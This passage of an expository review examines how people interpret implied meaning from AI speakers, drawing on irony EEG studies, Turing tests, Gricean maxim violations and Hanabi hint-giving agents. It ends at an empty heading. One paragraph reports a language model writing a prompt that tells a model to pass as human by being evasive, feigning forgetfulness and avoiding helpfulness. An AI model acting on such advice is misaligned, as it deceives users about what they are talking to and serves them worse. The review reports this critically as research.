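If only some files are damaged, the speaker has to say "some". If all of them are, the speaker gives "all" a weight of 1 and "some" a weight of 0.5 to the power α. At α = 1 the weights are 1 and 0.5, so the speaker says "some" a third of the time. A pragmatic listener who hears "some" compares 1 with 1/3 and gives "not all" a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 0.75. At α = 4 the weight of "some" falls to 0.0625, so the speaker says "some" about 6% of the time when all the files are damaged, and the probability of "not all" rises to 0.94.

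A listener who assumes the speaker chooses words less carefully therefore infers less from the same word. Even at α = 0, the probability is 0.67 rather than one half, because a speaker who chooses true statements at random would sometimes say "all" when all the files were damaged. The listener also has to guess α. A user who assumes the chatbot's α is 4 when it is really 1 will be 94% sure of a conclusion that is right 75% of the time.

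The calculation requires only an expectation about how the speaker chooses words, not a claim about whether it is conscious. But this simple version assumes that the speaker knows the state of every file. It leaves out the condition Mill added, so a user still has to ask separately whether the chatbot looked.

Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2025), in *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, tested how the speaker affects interpretation, using a game with the same structure as the "some" example. Participants saw a red square, a red triangle and a third object, and received the message "red". They knew that the sender had a card for "triangle" but none for "square". A sender who meant the triangle could have sent the "triangle" card, so the square is the better guess. "Red" corresponds to "some", the square to "not all" and the triangle to "all".

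The researchers told some participants that the sender was an adult and others that it was a four-year-old. Participants divided 100 points between the objects according to what they thought the sender meant. In the first experiment, with 79 people, those told the sender was an adult gave the square 70.8 points on average, and those told it was a child gave it 57.3.

The children in that cover story were sending messages to an alien, which could have affected the answers. In a second experiment, with 160 people, the researchers removed the alien and showed a photograph of a child. The averages were 70.7 and 62.2, so part of the original difference may have come from the alien. When the researchers only told participants that the sender was a child, they found no clear effect. A label saying that the speaker is an AI may likewise have little effect unless something keeps the user aware of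 it.

Both averages for the child are too low for the model to explain by a poor opinion of the sender alone. In the version Mayn and colleagues use, the listener assigns probability λ to the sender being perfectly rational and the remaining probability to the sender picking true messages at random. Their equations give the square a share of 2 / (3 − λ), which has a minimum of 67 points, at λ = 0. The averages are lower than this because many participants divided their points about equally between the two red objects, as a literal listener would. Participants did this with adult senders too, but more often with child senders.

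Mayn and colleagues think that some people most likely reason less deeply from the start when the sender is a child. They also report that in a similar game, people took messages literally when told that a basic computer program was sending them. Users with a low opinion of a chatbot may therefore stop looking for hints.

Psycholinguists use the term *speaker effect* for any influence of the speaker's identity on how people understand language. *Speaker effects in language comprehension* (Wu and Cai, 2026) gives the example of the name "Kevin", which brings to mind a middle-aged workmate when a colleague says it and a classmate when a school-age son does.

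The effects extend to how people interpret a speaker's omissions. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, describe experiments with statements such as "some people have noses with two nostrils", which is true but oddly weak. Readers found such statements more sensible when they believed that a non-native speaker had written them. In another study, a speaker looked into a refrigerator and mentioned the bananas and apples but not the pears. Such an omission implies nothing if people think the speaker was unable to mention the pears, and participants attributed it to inability, rather than unwillingness, about twice as often for a non-native speaker as for a native one.

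### Irony from an AI companion

When a remark sounds ironic, listeners have to decide whether the speaker intended the irony or made a mistake. Someone who says "You're always so punctual!" to a friend who arrives late is either being ironic or has lost track of the time. In *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, Rao, Wu and Cai (2025) used this ambiguity to test whether people treat an AI as meaning what it implies.

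Their 59 participants, all native Mandarin speakers, read short dialogues. In one, a person says "I ate fried chicken all day today" and the other party answers "You ate so healthily!" In the literal version, the person had eaten salad. The researchers told 29 participants that an AI companion had written the answers and the other 30 that a person had. In fact, the researchers had scripted all the dialogues, so both groups read the same words. To keep participants from thinking of a particular product, they described the AI as a system built in their own laboratory.

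Each participant read 40 ironic dialogues, 40 literal ones and 80 neutral fillers while electrodes recorded their brain activity. Afterwards they reread the ironic and literal dialogues. Whenever an answer did not fit what came before, they said whether it was irony, a misunderstanding, politeness or something else.

| Judgement of the ironic answers | AI companion | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Irony | 634 | 842 |
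| Misunderstanding | 455 | 177 |
| Politeness | 40 | 102 |

These figures count judgements rather than people. The AI group judged about 55% of the ironic dialogues they read to be irony and 39% to be misunderstandings, compared with 70% and 15% for the human group. Irony was still the most common interpretation of the AI's remarks. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain because the study had so few people. In the researchers' model, the AI label lowered the odds of an ironic interpretation by between 37% and 92%.

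When participants judged a remark ironic, the two groups were about equally likely to find it sarcastic rather than humorous. Rao and colleagues infer that people hesitate mainly over whether an AI intended anything, and then interpret its irony much as they would a person's. They call this a *partial* intentional stance.

The word "misunderstanding" weakens that interpretation. Rao and colleagues treat this answer as a refusal of the intentional stance, but saying that an AI companion misunderstood someone still explains its behaviour by what it took the person to mean. Dennett's stance allows for false beliefs. Participants clearly credited the AI with fewer ironic intentions, but they may not have seen less of a mind behind the remarks. An answer option such as "the program malfunctioned" would have tested this better.

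The procedure may also have encouraged doubt. The AI group rated AI for sincerity and trustworthiness before reading any dialogues, on scales that included "artificial" against "genuine" and "performed" against "heartfelt". The human group filled in the same scales at the end. Rao and colleagues also suggest that some of the scripted answers may have seemed unnatural, and that participants may have called these mistakes when an AI made them but been too polite to say so of a person. The participants were also reading other people's conversations, whereas a user who has chatted with the same companion for months would know whether it jokes.

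People showed less reluctance in an earlier study by Utsumi, Watanabe and Wakayama, which Rao and colleagues cite. Participants rated a computer's ironic remarks about as ironic and intentional as a person's, although the computer was far simpler than a language model. They may have been following social habits without thinking, or crediting the programmer with the intention. People also rate a computer's performance more kindly when that same computer asks for the rating, and they hardly need to believe it has feelings to do so.

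Rao and colleagues suggest that people used to respond to AI automatically but now, because it is more capable, consider whether it means what it says. That may be true, but the two irony studies differed in language, design and perhaps the kind of irony, so comparing them can't show that people's responses changed over time.

### What the smaller brain response means

Researchers record small voltage changes through electrodes on the scalp and average them over many trials to see how the brain responds to a particular word. The *P600* is a positive shift that begins around half a second after the word. Researchers first associated it with sentences that need reanalysis, such as ungrammatical ones. In studies of irony, they interpret it as a sign of the effort of rejecting the literal meaning and working out the intended one.

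Rao and colleagues measured responses to a descriptive word, such as "healthily", in ironic and literal versions of an answer. The P600 effect, the extra voltage this word produced in the ironic version, averaged 0.35 microvolts when participants thought an AI had written the answer and 0.62 when they thought a person had. The effect on an earlier response, the P200, was also smaller for AI (0.21 against 0.50), while the effect on the P300, which comes between the two, did not clearly differ. Rao and colleagues conclude that readers put less effort into recovering an AI's intended meaning.

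The difference in voltage between the groups may partly reflect the difference already found in their judgements. The analysis left out dialogues whose literal meaning a participant had misjudged, but it combined remarks that participants took as irony with those they took as misunderstandings. If a P600 effect occurred only when participants took a remark as irony, the AI group's lower rate of ironic interpretations would by itself reduce the average from 0.62 to about 0.48, which is roughly half of the observed difference.

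The difference is also less certain than its p-value of 0.001 suggests, and the participants' judgements are much better evidence. Rao and colleagues analysed roughly 260,000 readings from 62 electrodes, but neighbouring electrodes record much the same signal, and all the readings came from 59 people. Their P600 model did not allow for some people responding more strongly to irony than others, so it probably overstates the precision of the comparison. The standard error of the difference between AI and human was 0.53 in the P300 analysis, which let that difference vary from dialogue to dialogue, and 0.09 in the P600 analysis, which did not. A standard error near 0.53 would make the P600 result inconclusive.

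Even if the voltages are right, they are hard to interpret. Within the AI group, people who rated AI as more trustworthy had smaller P600 effects. The estimated effect is 0.38 microvolts for someone with average trust, and it falls by 0.40 for each standard deviation increase in trust. It would be practically zero at one standard deviation above average and 0.78 at one standard deviation below, which is more than the researchers' estimate of 0.69 for irony from a person.

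Rao and colleagues interpret a small P600 in two ways. When they compare AI with people, they take it to mean that readers are less interested in the AI's intentions. When they compare readers who trust AI with readers who don't, they say that trust makes an AI's irony easier to understand, so that it takes less effort. Applying the first interpretation to both comparisons would imply that the readers who trusted AI most attributed almost no intention to it and that those who distrusted it treated it like a human speaker, a conclusion Rao and colleagues do not draw.

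Both explanations are possible, since a reader may put in little effort either because the meaning is obvious or because it doesn't seem worth finding, and the voltage can't distinguish between the two. The judgements could help. If easier understanding is the explanation, the people who trusted AI more should have recognised its irony at least as often as the others. If they recognised it less often, the smaller response would look more like indifference. Rao and colleagues don't report this comparison, although they have published the data needed to make it.

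The trust result is fragile because it rests on 29 people. When Rao and colleagues tested whether trust changed the P200, they let the response to irony vary between participants and found no effect, with a standard error of 0.37. The P600 analysis did not allow for this variation, and its standard error was 0.07.

### Errors and jokes

The same three researchers have also recorded responses to errors and puns that participants believed a language model had written. The table also includes the *N400*, a negative shift that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and tends to be larger when the word is hard to fit into its context.

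| Material | Response when readers think an AI wrote it, compared with a human |
|---|---|
| Implausible words | Smaller N400, larger late response |
| Grammatical errors | Larger P600 |
| Puns | Smaller N400, larger late positive potential |
| Irony | Smaller P200 and P600, similar P300 |

The results for grammatical errors make it hard to use the P600 to measure how much intention people attribute. Readers had a larger P600 when they thought a language model had made the errors, but they probably didn't see more intention behind them. The researchers suggest that these errors surprised readers more because people expect a language model's grammar to be correct. If expectations can raise the P600 for errors, they may also lower it for irony.

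The pun study also suggests that expectations matter. Rao and colleagues interpret the smaller N400 as a sign that readers initially made less effort to resolve the odd wording. The later response, which they associate with emotion and with revising one's view of the speaker, was larger. In their account, readers expected little from the AI and then had to adjust when the joke worked. People who trusted AI more had a larger late response to its puns but a smaller one to its irony. The two late responses are different measures, but together they don't suggest a simple rule for whether trust makes people hear more or less intention.

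Wu and Cai, who also co-authored the irony experiment, have since proposed an explanation based on such expectations. In their model, listeners separately estimate how reliably a speaker's words match the intended message and how much the speaker knows about the world. They suggest that people rate an AI high on reliable wording and low on knowledge, and a non-native speaker the reverse. They illustrate the model with assumed rather than measured values, giving an AI 0.97 for reliable wording and 0.25 for knowledge, and a native adult 0.85 for both.

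A mistake becomes a more likely explanation of "You ate so healthily!" if the speaker is an AI that may not know fried chicken is unhealthy or may have missed what the person said. Participants chose irony over misunderstanding by about 4.8 to 1 when the speaker was a person and 1.4 to 1 when it was an AI. These counts are consistent with participants thinking that the odds of a mistake rather than a joke were roughly three and a half times as high for an AI. That may be a reasonable estimate, because chatbots do misread people and seldom tease them unless asked to. Wu and Cai say their account is compatible with a partly withheld intentional stance, but it doesn't need one.

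If people hear less irony from an AI because it is a machine, they should continue to do so however competent they think it is. If they do so because they expect it to make mistakes, the difference should shrink as AI gains a better reputation. Wu and Cai predict that people's weaker reaction to nonsense from an AI will also disappear as its reputation improves, and even reverse if people come to think that it knows more than a person. An experimenter could test the two explanations now by attributing the same remarks to an AI with an excellent record and to a person who often misses the point. If participants heard more irony from the AI, expected mistakes would matter more than whether the speaker was human.

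## How breaking conversational norms changes perceived humanness

A chatbot that ignores what the user has just said tends to seem like a machine. A rude or evasive chatbot can seem more human, but unpleasant. Most of the evidence comes from *Turing tests*, in which judges try to tell machines from people. In older tests, the "machine" was either a simple program that soon lost track of the conversation or a person imitating such a program. Current language models rarely lose track, so irrelevant replies now seldom reveal that they are machines. In a recent Finnish test, judges who looked for a human style of writing picked the machine as the human more often than they picked the actual person.

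### Rude and evasive programs in the Loebner contest

*Pragmatics in human-computer conversations* (Saygin and Cicekli, 2002) examines transcripts from the Loebner Prize Contest, an annual competition in which programs took Turing tests. Programs that broke Grice's maxims usually revealed that they were not human, but the effect depended on the maxim. Saygin's 1999 thesis, *Turing Test and Conversation*, describes a survey in which 87 adults read 14 excerpts and answered two questionnaires, one about which maxims the speakers had broken and one about whether the program behaved like a human.

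The table gives two percentages for each answer. The first comes from readers who had already studied the excerpts without knowing that programs were involved, and the second from readers who knew from the start.

| What the program did | Maxim it broke, according to readers | Readers who found it human-like |
|---|---|---|
| Played a cleaner who swears when asked about a theft | Manner (81%, 83%) | 98%, 78% |
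| Insulted the judge without provocation | Manner (95%, 90%) | 75%, 63% |
| Would not give its name | Quantity (74%, 73%) | 36%, 35% |
| Defined the Internet as a Canadian comedy show | Quality (85%, 83%) | 15%, 17% |
| Answered a mention of Perth with a geography lesson | Quantity (93%, 93%) | 10%, 15% |
| Answered a question about typing speed by comparing male and female runners | Relation (90%, 86%) | 5%, 12% |

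The results for Manner need careful interpretation because the questionnaire described a speaker who breaks this maxim as "ambiguous, obscure, rude, over-reactive" or otherwise inappropriate, while Grice's maxim covers only clarity. The cleaner was clear but angry, and of the 39 readers in the first group who found him human-like, 36 also said that he displayed emotions.

Obscurity may help a program seem human in a different way. Readers found another program both irrelevant and odd in manner, but only 45% of the first group and 61% of the second denied that it was human-like, compared with 80% and 76% for the remark about runners. Readers might take an irrelevant remark as a joke if the speaker seems whimsical.

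People also have ordinary reasons to say too little. Someone who won't tell a stranger their name may be cautious, bored or unfriendly. The evasive program did better than its 36% suggests, because no more readers disagreed than agreed that it was human-like, even though it had also answered "Are you a man or a woman?" with "Fine, thanks for talking." Saying too much is harder to excuse. In the 1991 contest, judges mistook a real woman for a program because she knew too much about Shakespeare.

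Many readers found human explanations for even the worst replies, such as drugs or psychiatric illness, before they learned that programs were involved. As in the irony experiment, how people interpret an odd remark depends on who they think is speaking.

The survey can't separate the effect of breaking a maxim from the effect of the particular excerpt. Saygin chose the excerpts, and most of the violations in the table appear in only one or two of them. About 70% of readers also called the answer about the Internet irrelevant, so its poor rating may have had little to do with falsehood.

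### One man playing both the human and the machine

Jacquet, Baratgin and Jamet (2019), in *Cooperation in Online Conversations*, controlled the violations much more closely. In their experiment, 86 native English speakers each had two online conversations of up to 15 minutes, with partners who both used the name Andrew. The researchers said that one Andrew was an AI. In fact, the same male psychology student played both, in random order. As the human he talked normally, and as the AI he broke one maxim as often as he could. Each participant encountered one kind of violation:

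- Quantity: Andrew gave too little information. When a participant asked whether he had pets, he replied, "Maybe. Do you?"
- Relation: Andrew ignored earlier messages and fell back on generic remarks. When he asked a participant about children and heard that there were two, he replied, "Cool. Do you like games?"
- Manner: Andrew put his clauses in the wrong order. When a participant asked what he was up to, he replied, "Probably getting some sleep and then watching TV. Not much."

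The researchers timed participants' replies as a rough measure of how much effort Andrew's messages took to process. Long messages take longer to read and long replies take longer to type, so they used the conversations with the "human" Andrew to estimate a normal response time:

D = 0.15Cₑ + 0.36Cₚ − 0.0004CₑCₚ + 9.2

D is the expected time in seconds, Cₑ is the number of characters in Andrew's message and Cₚ is the number in the participant's reply. If Andrew's message has 40 characters and the reply has 50, the expected time is 32.4 seconds, so a participant who takes 40 seconds has deviated by 7.6 seconds. The table gives the average deviations in conversations with the "AI", and how many participants identified it.

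| Andrew's message | Replies timed | Mean deviation | Participants who identified the "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violation | 525 | −1.20 s | n/a |
| Quantity | 275 | 0.94 s | 17 of 30 (57%) |
| Relation | 114 | 7.57 s | 20 of 27 (74%) |
| Manner | 164 | 2.68 s | 18 of 29 (62%) |

Irrelevant messages, which violate the maxim of Relation, slowed people down by almost nine seconds compared with ordinary ones. This was the only clear delay, although the delay for Manner violations came close (p = 0.06). Relation was also the only condition in which participants identified the "AI" clearly more often than the 50% expected from guessing.

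### Effort and effect

Jacquet and colleagues explain the delays with *relevance theory*, which Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson developed from Grice's work. According to this theory, a remark is more relevant the more it changes what the listener believes and the less effort it takes to process. Listeners assume by default that a remark will be worth the effort.

"Maybe" tells the participant almost nothing about Andrew's pets, but it takes little effort to interpret, since the participant can quickly conclude that Andrew is bored or not talkative. The reply about sleep and television contains everything the participant wanted to know, but in an awkward order. "Do you like games?" is worse because the participant may spend effort looking for a connection with the two children, perhaps games that they play, and learn nothing.

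However, effort does not fully explain who seemed human. Men took about 4.5 seconds longer to reply after an uninformative message than after an ordinary one, yet only 7 of 16 identified the Andrew who sent such messages as the AI. How people explain an odd reply probably matters more than how long they spend on it. They can attribute a reply of "maybe" to boredom, but a bored person would seldom forget within seconds that somebody has children.

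The delays may occur because people are slow to respond to anything unexpected, rather than because they are searching for implied meaning. Jacquet and colleagues mention *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of how probable something is in its context. An irrelevant reply is improbable, so its surprisal is high.

A change of topic can also leave the participant with a harder question. After another participant said that he had three children, Andrew asked, "What do you like to do in general?" That question takes longer to answer than one about the children's names. To separate the effect of changing the topic from the effect of asking a harder question, an experimenter would have to compare equally open questions that did and did not follow from the conversation.

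### How firm the results are

Relation violations were the rarest, at about four per participant compared with nine for Quantity, because Andrew could produce one only when a participant wrote something that made no sense without the earlier messages, such as "3". Irrelevance still had the largest effect on response times, but that estimate is based on few replies, which varied widely.

The analysis also treats every reply as independent, although each participant wrote many. If replies by the same person had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error of the difference between irrelevant and ordinary messages would rise from about 2.3 to 3.0 seconds. A difference of 8.8 seconds would still be unlikely to arise by chance, but the evidence for a delay after jumbled clauses would become weak.

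The identification rates are less convincing. Although 74% is clearly better than guessing, the rates for the three conditions don't clearly differ from one another (a chi-squared test on the counts gives p of about 0.38). The experiment alone therefore doesn't establish that irrelevance looks more mechanical than saying too little. Saygin's readers, who judged real programs, also found irrelevance especially mechanical, which strengthens the case.

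Men and women seemed to react differently. After irrelevant messages, women took 12.0 seconds longer than expected to reply, and men took 3.9 seconds longer. In that condition, 11 of 13 women and 9 of 14 men identified the AI. With jumbled clauses, 6 of 13 women and 12 of 16 men did. Jacquet and colleagues treat these differences as hypotheses because direct comparisons of the delays between men and women were inconclusive. They suggest that women wrote more of the short, context-dependent messages that "AI" Andrew could not handle. But women sent 52 of the timed replies to irrelevant messages and men sent 62, so women did not encounter more of these violations.

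A student played both roles without any AI, which kept grammar and vocabulary similar across them. But he knew which role he was playing and may have changed more than he meant to. His rules also imitated the chatbots of the time, which often had no memory of what a user had said. Even if people reliably take such lapses as a sign of a machine, the finding applies only to chatbots that still have them.

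### When human-like replies are less helpful

An uninformative reply can make a chatbot less helpful without making it seem less human. For example, a chatbot that tells a customer their late parcel "should turn up at some point" may well sound like a bored employee, but the reply is useless.

It is less certain that an uninformative reply makes a chatbot seem *more* human. In Jacquet and colleagues' experiment, 9 of 16 men but only 4 of 14 women thought the uninformative Andrew was the human. By contrast, the geography lesson about Western Australia looked mechanical, but someone who had asked where the state's borders are would have wanted it.

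Saygin recommends that programs designed to give information follow the maxims. Saygin thinks a consistently rude or evasive program could pass a Turing test and still have no practical use.

Language models can produce much the same advice. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, asked one to write a prompt that would help a model pass as human. The stated aim of the resulting prompt was "not to appear intelligent or helpful", and most of its advice would make a customer service chatbot worse. It recommended short answers and occasional evasiveness, allowed the model to forget details, and warned it against understanding everything too quickly.

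The conflict is probably smaller when users want something done. Rapp, Boldi and colleagues (2023), in *How Do People Ascribe Humanness to Chatbots?*, studied 1,060 real conversations with a customer service chatbot. They concluded that the abilities that matter most to how human it seems are those that help users reach their goals, including recognising their emotions. The setting users had in mind also mattered, and some might write as if filling in a complaint form. Rapp and colleagues inferred this from how users addressed the chatbot, without asking them, so a polite or curt message may sometimes have reflected only the user's habits. A judge in a Turing test, however, doesn't need the chatbot's help and can enjoy an evasive answer that would annoy a customer. A designer who improves a chatbot's score in such a test may therefore be making it less useful, and users won't necessarily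 trust it because it seems human.

### Agents that hold back out of consideration

Doing less than expected can also look considerate if people see a reason for it. The Japanese word *enryo* means holding back out of regard for what others need or want. In *Enryo as Considerate Action-Refraining*, Kawai, Fuse and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would see enryo in a computer-controlled player.

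Two people and the computer player each steered a basket and worked as a team to catch 15 falling apples. The team gained 100 points for each catch and lost 100 for each dropped apple or collision. One version of the computer player always headed straight for the apple. The other stopped and shuffled back and forth whenever a person was closer to the apple. The researchers chose this movement partly so that nobody would think the program had frozen.

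Twenty students played with both versions. They saw more enryo in the version that held back, liked it more and rated it as more human-like. Another 173 people each watched a recording of one version. Ratings of enryo and liking were again higher for the version that held back, but ratings of human-likeness were not significantly higher.

Kawai and colleagues suggest that the players found it more human-like because it was responding to their own movements. Another possible explanation is that the players could compare both versions, while each viewer had seen only one. Showing both recordings to the same viewers would help show which explanation is right.

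People may also have liked the considerate version because the other one kept going even after a person had reached the apple, which caused collisions and cost the team points. An experimenter could check this by removing the penalty, or by giving both versions the same number of collisions. Kawai and colleagues also warn that people unfamiliar with enryo might see only hesitation.

The game involved no conversation with the computer player, so its results apply only loosely to chatbots. They do suggest that a short reply will look considerate only if the user can tell why it is short. Andrew's "Maybe" came with no explanation, but a user who has just mentioned a train leaving in two minutes can tell why an answer is only one line long.

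### What gives a language model away now

*Who are you?* (2026) describes an earlier online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a language model. Players correctly identified the model in 60% of the games against one. More recent models have passed as human for longer. Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen tested conversations of five and 15 minutes, and Jones says it is "relatively easy" to prompt models to be indistinguishable from people (UC San Diego, *AI can seem more human than real humans*, 2026). But according to Segersven and Henttonen, the models in such studies passed only when researchers wrote elaborate instructions for them.

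Segersven and Henttonen ran their own test in Finnish in May 2026. They expected judges to do better than chance, because models are trained on less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. Each of 36 judges questioned another participant and ChatGPT 5.2, and saw the two answers side by side. 17 judges correctly identified the human, 16 mistook the model for the human, and 3 were undecided.

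With so few judges, the test could have missed a moderate ability to spot the model, such as about 64% of judges being right and 28% wrong. The judges explained their choice after every question, and these explanations show which cues they used. The last column gives the number of right answers minus wrong answers, divided by the number of rounds, so 0 is no better than guessing.

| What the judge relied on | Rounds | Score |
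|---|---|---|
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories or tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
| Wording, grammar and slang | 58 | −0.35 |
| Known habits and limits of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Experience of the physical world | 14 | 0.00 |
| Coherence with earlier messages | 9 | −0.11 |

Judges did worst when they relied on language. In 23 rounds they cited colloquial Finnish as evidence of a human, and they were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. One judge asked what advice the partners would give their ten-year-old selves. The judge mistook the model for the human, choosing its chatty answer with a missing comma over one that recommended buying Bitcoin at 18. In earlier tests of this kind, where people pretended to belong to another group, language had been the most reliable clue.

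What a conversation partner talks about may reveal more about whether it is human than how it talks. Segersven and Henttonen cite an earlier test in which a model could give the facts and use the slang of rock climbing but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. In the Finnish test, signs of a personal self helped judges only a little, and the judges who relied on them were less confident at the end.

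Older programs had been recognisable because they said too much, so the researchers also told ChatGPT to match the length of the human's answer. A chatbot without that instruction may be much easier to recognise, as the prompt's warnings against lists and textbook-like structure suggest.

Other tests have found that machines can still often be told apart from people. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges correctly classified 84% of the spoken dialogues between a person and a machine. Voices presumably gave them more clues than text would have. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) tested whether language models could tell which of two written dialogues was between two people. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, chose correctly 78% of the time. The text evidently contained usable clues, though the score doesn't show what they were.

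Irrelevant replies no longer seem to be one of the main clues that a speaker is a machine. Finnish judges relied on coherence in only 9 of 178 rounds and were wrong slightly more often than right. Unlike Andrew when he played the AI, ChatGPT could see its earlier exchanges with the judge, and the prompt allowed it to be a little inconsistent. A reply unrelated to the judge's last message would probably still look mechanical, but current models seldom write one.

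A chatbot may still give subtly irrelevant replies if it misses a hint and answers the speaker's words without addressing what the speaker meant. The best models often missed hints in remarks from real telephone conversations. A judge could look for such misses by hinting at something and seeing whether the partner picks it up.

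## Hints and coordination in shared tasks

When people work on a task with a program, researchers can measure whether implied meaning helps them as well as whether they like it. Much of this research uses the card game Hanabi. In one study, people made far fewer mistakes with programs that chose hints for what they implied than with one that chose them for their literal content. In another, people more often mistook a program that gave implied hints for a person. It is less clear whether programs benefit from looking for implied meaning in people's hints. The team's score was also a poor predictor of which partner people liked.

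### How a hint works in Hanabi

Hanabi players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's cards but their own. The 50 cards come in five colours and are numbered 1 to 5, and the team tries to build a pile of each colour in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared hint tokens to point out every card of one colour or number in another player's hand. Discarding a card recovers a token. Playing a card that doesn't fit its pile is a mistake, and the third mistake ends the game. The score is the number of cards played correctly, up to 25.

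Suppose Ana and Ben have already played the red 1 and the red 2. Ana points to one card in Ben's hand and says it is red. Ben learns from the literal meaning that this card is red and his other four are not. If he can see no other red cards, eight are unaccounted for: two 1s, one 2, two 3s, two 4s and the 5. Only a 3 can go on the pile next, so based on the literal information, Ben has a 25% chance of playing the card successfully.

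Ben can infer more, because Ana can see the card and had to spend a token to give the hint. She had little reason to do that for a card he can't use yet, so she probably wants him to play it, which would mean it is a 3. If she would always give this hint for a red 3 but only one time in ten for any other red card, the chance that playing the card succeeds rises from 25% to 77%.

A literal-minded partner in Ben's place would keep the card until it also knew the number, so Ana would have to spend a second token. The opposite mismatch can do more damage. If Ana had mentioned the red card without considering whether Ben could use it, he would still have played it, and three times out of four that would have been a mistake. *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019) describes another convention, discarding unidentified cards from oldest to newest, and warns that conventions easily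 backfire if players don't share them.

Hanabi studies have an advantage over most chatbot studies because the program only points at cards, so warmth or politeness can't explain the results. Researchers can also build a program that gives hints with implied meanings but takes its partner's hints literally.

### An agent built on Grice's maxims

In *An Intentional AI for Hanabi* (2017), Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba compared three such programs, or agents. The baseline, Outer, plays a card only if it is certain to fit. It gives hints that add to its partner's knowledge, even if the partner cannot use them yet, and sometimes gives hints at random.

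The second agent, Intentional, first chooses a goal for each card: the person should play it, discard it, keep it, or discard it if necessary. It then predicts how the person would respond to every possible hint. It assumes that people expect a hint to be about something they can act on now (the maxim of Relation) and to concern the cards it points to (Manner). It therefore predicts that the person will play any indicated card that could be playable and discard any that could only be expendable. It rejects hints that would lead the person to play or discard the wrong card. It then chooses the remaining hint with the most points, counting 3 for each card the person would play, 2 for each useless card they would discard and 1 for each spare.

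Intentional still takes its partner's hints literally. The third agent, Full, gives hints the same way but also applies the prediction rule to the hints it receives, so it acts on what its partner implies.

In 10,000 simulated games for each pairing, two Outer agents averaged 12.8 points and two Full agents averaged 17.1. Two Intentional agents averaged 12.6, because each implied things that the other didn't pick up. Outer and Full together averaged 6.9. Full read intentions into hints that Outer had sometimes given at random, and Outer often lacked the complete information it needed to act on Full's hints.

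Eger and colleagues then assigned each of 224 people, most of them keen board gamers, to one of the agents for a first game. People scored higher with Intentional than with Outer (p < 0.0001). Full produced some very good games but many bad ones. Its scores were lower than Intentional's (p = 0.03) and not clearly different from Outer's (p = 0.07).

In those first games, it helped when the agent implied things, but there was no further benefit when it also acted on people's implied meanings. One reason may be that an agent that acts on a hint before it is certain of the meaning will sometimes be wrong. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) found that 15% of Full's own plays failed, while Intentional and Outer almost never played a card that could fail. The literal content of people's hints predicted a failure rate of 32% for Full's plays, so Full was still getting useful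 information from the hints. But three mistakes end the game, and people meeting Full for the first time did not always hint in the way it was built to interpret.

Across all 1,211 games, including later ones that people chose to play, Full clearly beat Outer and no longer differed significantly from Intentional. Eger and colleagues suggest that players learned to expect intentional behaviour. But the later games are weaker evidence because a few enthusiasts played many of them. Two people made 53% of the human plays in the released data, which cover 2,040 games.

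People who rated an agent as more intentional also enjoyed playing with it more (a rank correlation of 0.45) and thought it more skilled (0.52). Eger and colleagues take this as further evidence that players prefer agents that act intentionally. But each person gave all these ratings after the same game, so someone pleased with a good result may have rated everything generously.

### What people gained from the hints

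Fukushima and colleagues used the released games to estimate how much people had learned from hints beyond their literal content. For every card played, they calculated how likely it was to fail given only the visible cards and the literal content of the hints. For Ben's red card, this probability is 75%. They then defined

convention gap = average literal failure probability − actual failure rate

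If a partner's choice of hints conveys nothing beyond their literal meaning, the gap will be zero in the long run, however well the player uses them. This assumes a fair shuffle and a player with no information from outside the game. The first row of the table comes from games between people on hanab.live, a website whose players publish their conventions. The other rows show people's plays with each agent.

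| Partner | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Convention gap (percentage points) | Failures immediately after a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 | n/a |
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | 24.1 | 7.6% |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | 20.2 | 8.3% |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | 6.2 | 30.8% |

People took similar risks with all three agents, judging by the literal information, but failed about twice as often with Outer. The difference also appeared within individuals, as all 22 people who played at least three games with both Full and Outer had a larger gap with Full. Under the official rule that a third mistake reduces the score to zero, teams averaged 12.1 points with Intentional and 2.9 with Outer.

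Outer's hints contained slightly more literal information, ruling out an average of 39% of the possible identities of the cards in a person's hand, compared with about 36% for the other two agents. But only 44% of the cards they pointed to were playable, against 57% for Full and 59% for Intentional. People seem to have treated the hints as suggestions to play a card, which was sensible with Full and Intentional but harmful with Outer.

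The gap doesn't show that people reasoned as Grice describes, because someone who simply plays whichever card the agent points to will also do well if the agent points to playable cards. Either way, the person benefits from the agent's choice of hint.

People also played cards that no hint had pointed to. On hanab.live, 22% of these plays failed, compared with the 69% expected from the literal information. With the three agents, 84% failed, more than the expected 72%. Experienced pairs can infer information from when a hint is given or which card is newest. Some people may have relied on such conventions with agents that did not share them. People may also have been gambling in games that were going badly. The two groups of players were also already different.

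### Taking the agent for a person

Liang, Proft and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Communication of Actionable Information in Human-AI Teams*, looked at whether implicature makes a partner seem human. They paired people with either an agent that used implicature or one that scored hints by how much uncertainty they removed. Fukushima and colleagues report that 41% of people paired with the implicature agent thought their partner was human, compared with 24% for the other agent.

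The figures come from 246 completed surveys. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the 17-percentage-point difference is roughly 5 to 29 points, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance but could be small or large. The result fits the earlier finding that irrelevant replies look mechanical, since a hint about a card nobody can use yet is a little like a sudden change of subject.

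Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) report in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* that the implicature agent's average score with people was about 15, close to the average for Eger and colleagues' agent. They also note that the difference in human-likeness was the only significant result Liang and colleagues reported. Their experiment therefore supports the claim that implicature made the agent seem more human, but not that people liked it more or scored higher with it.

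### Understandable conventions and skill

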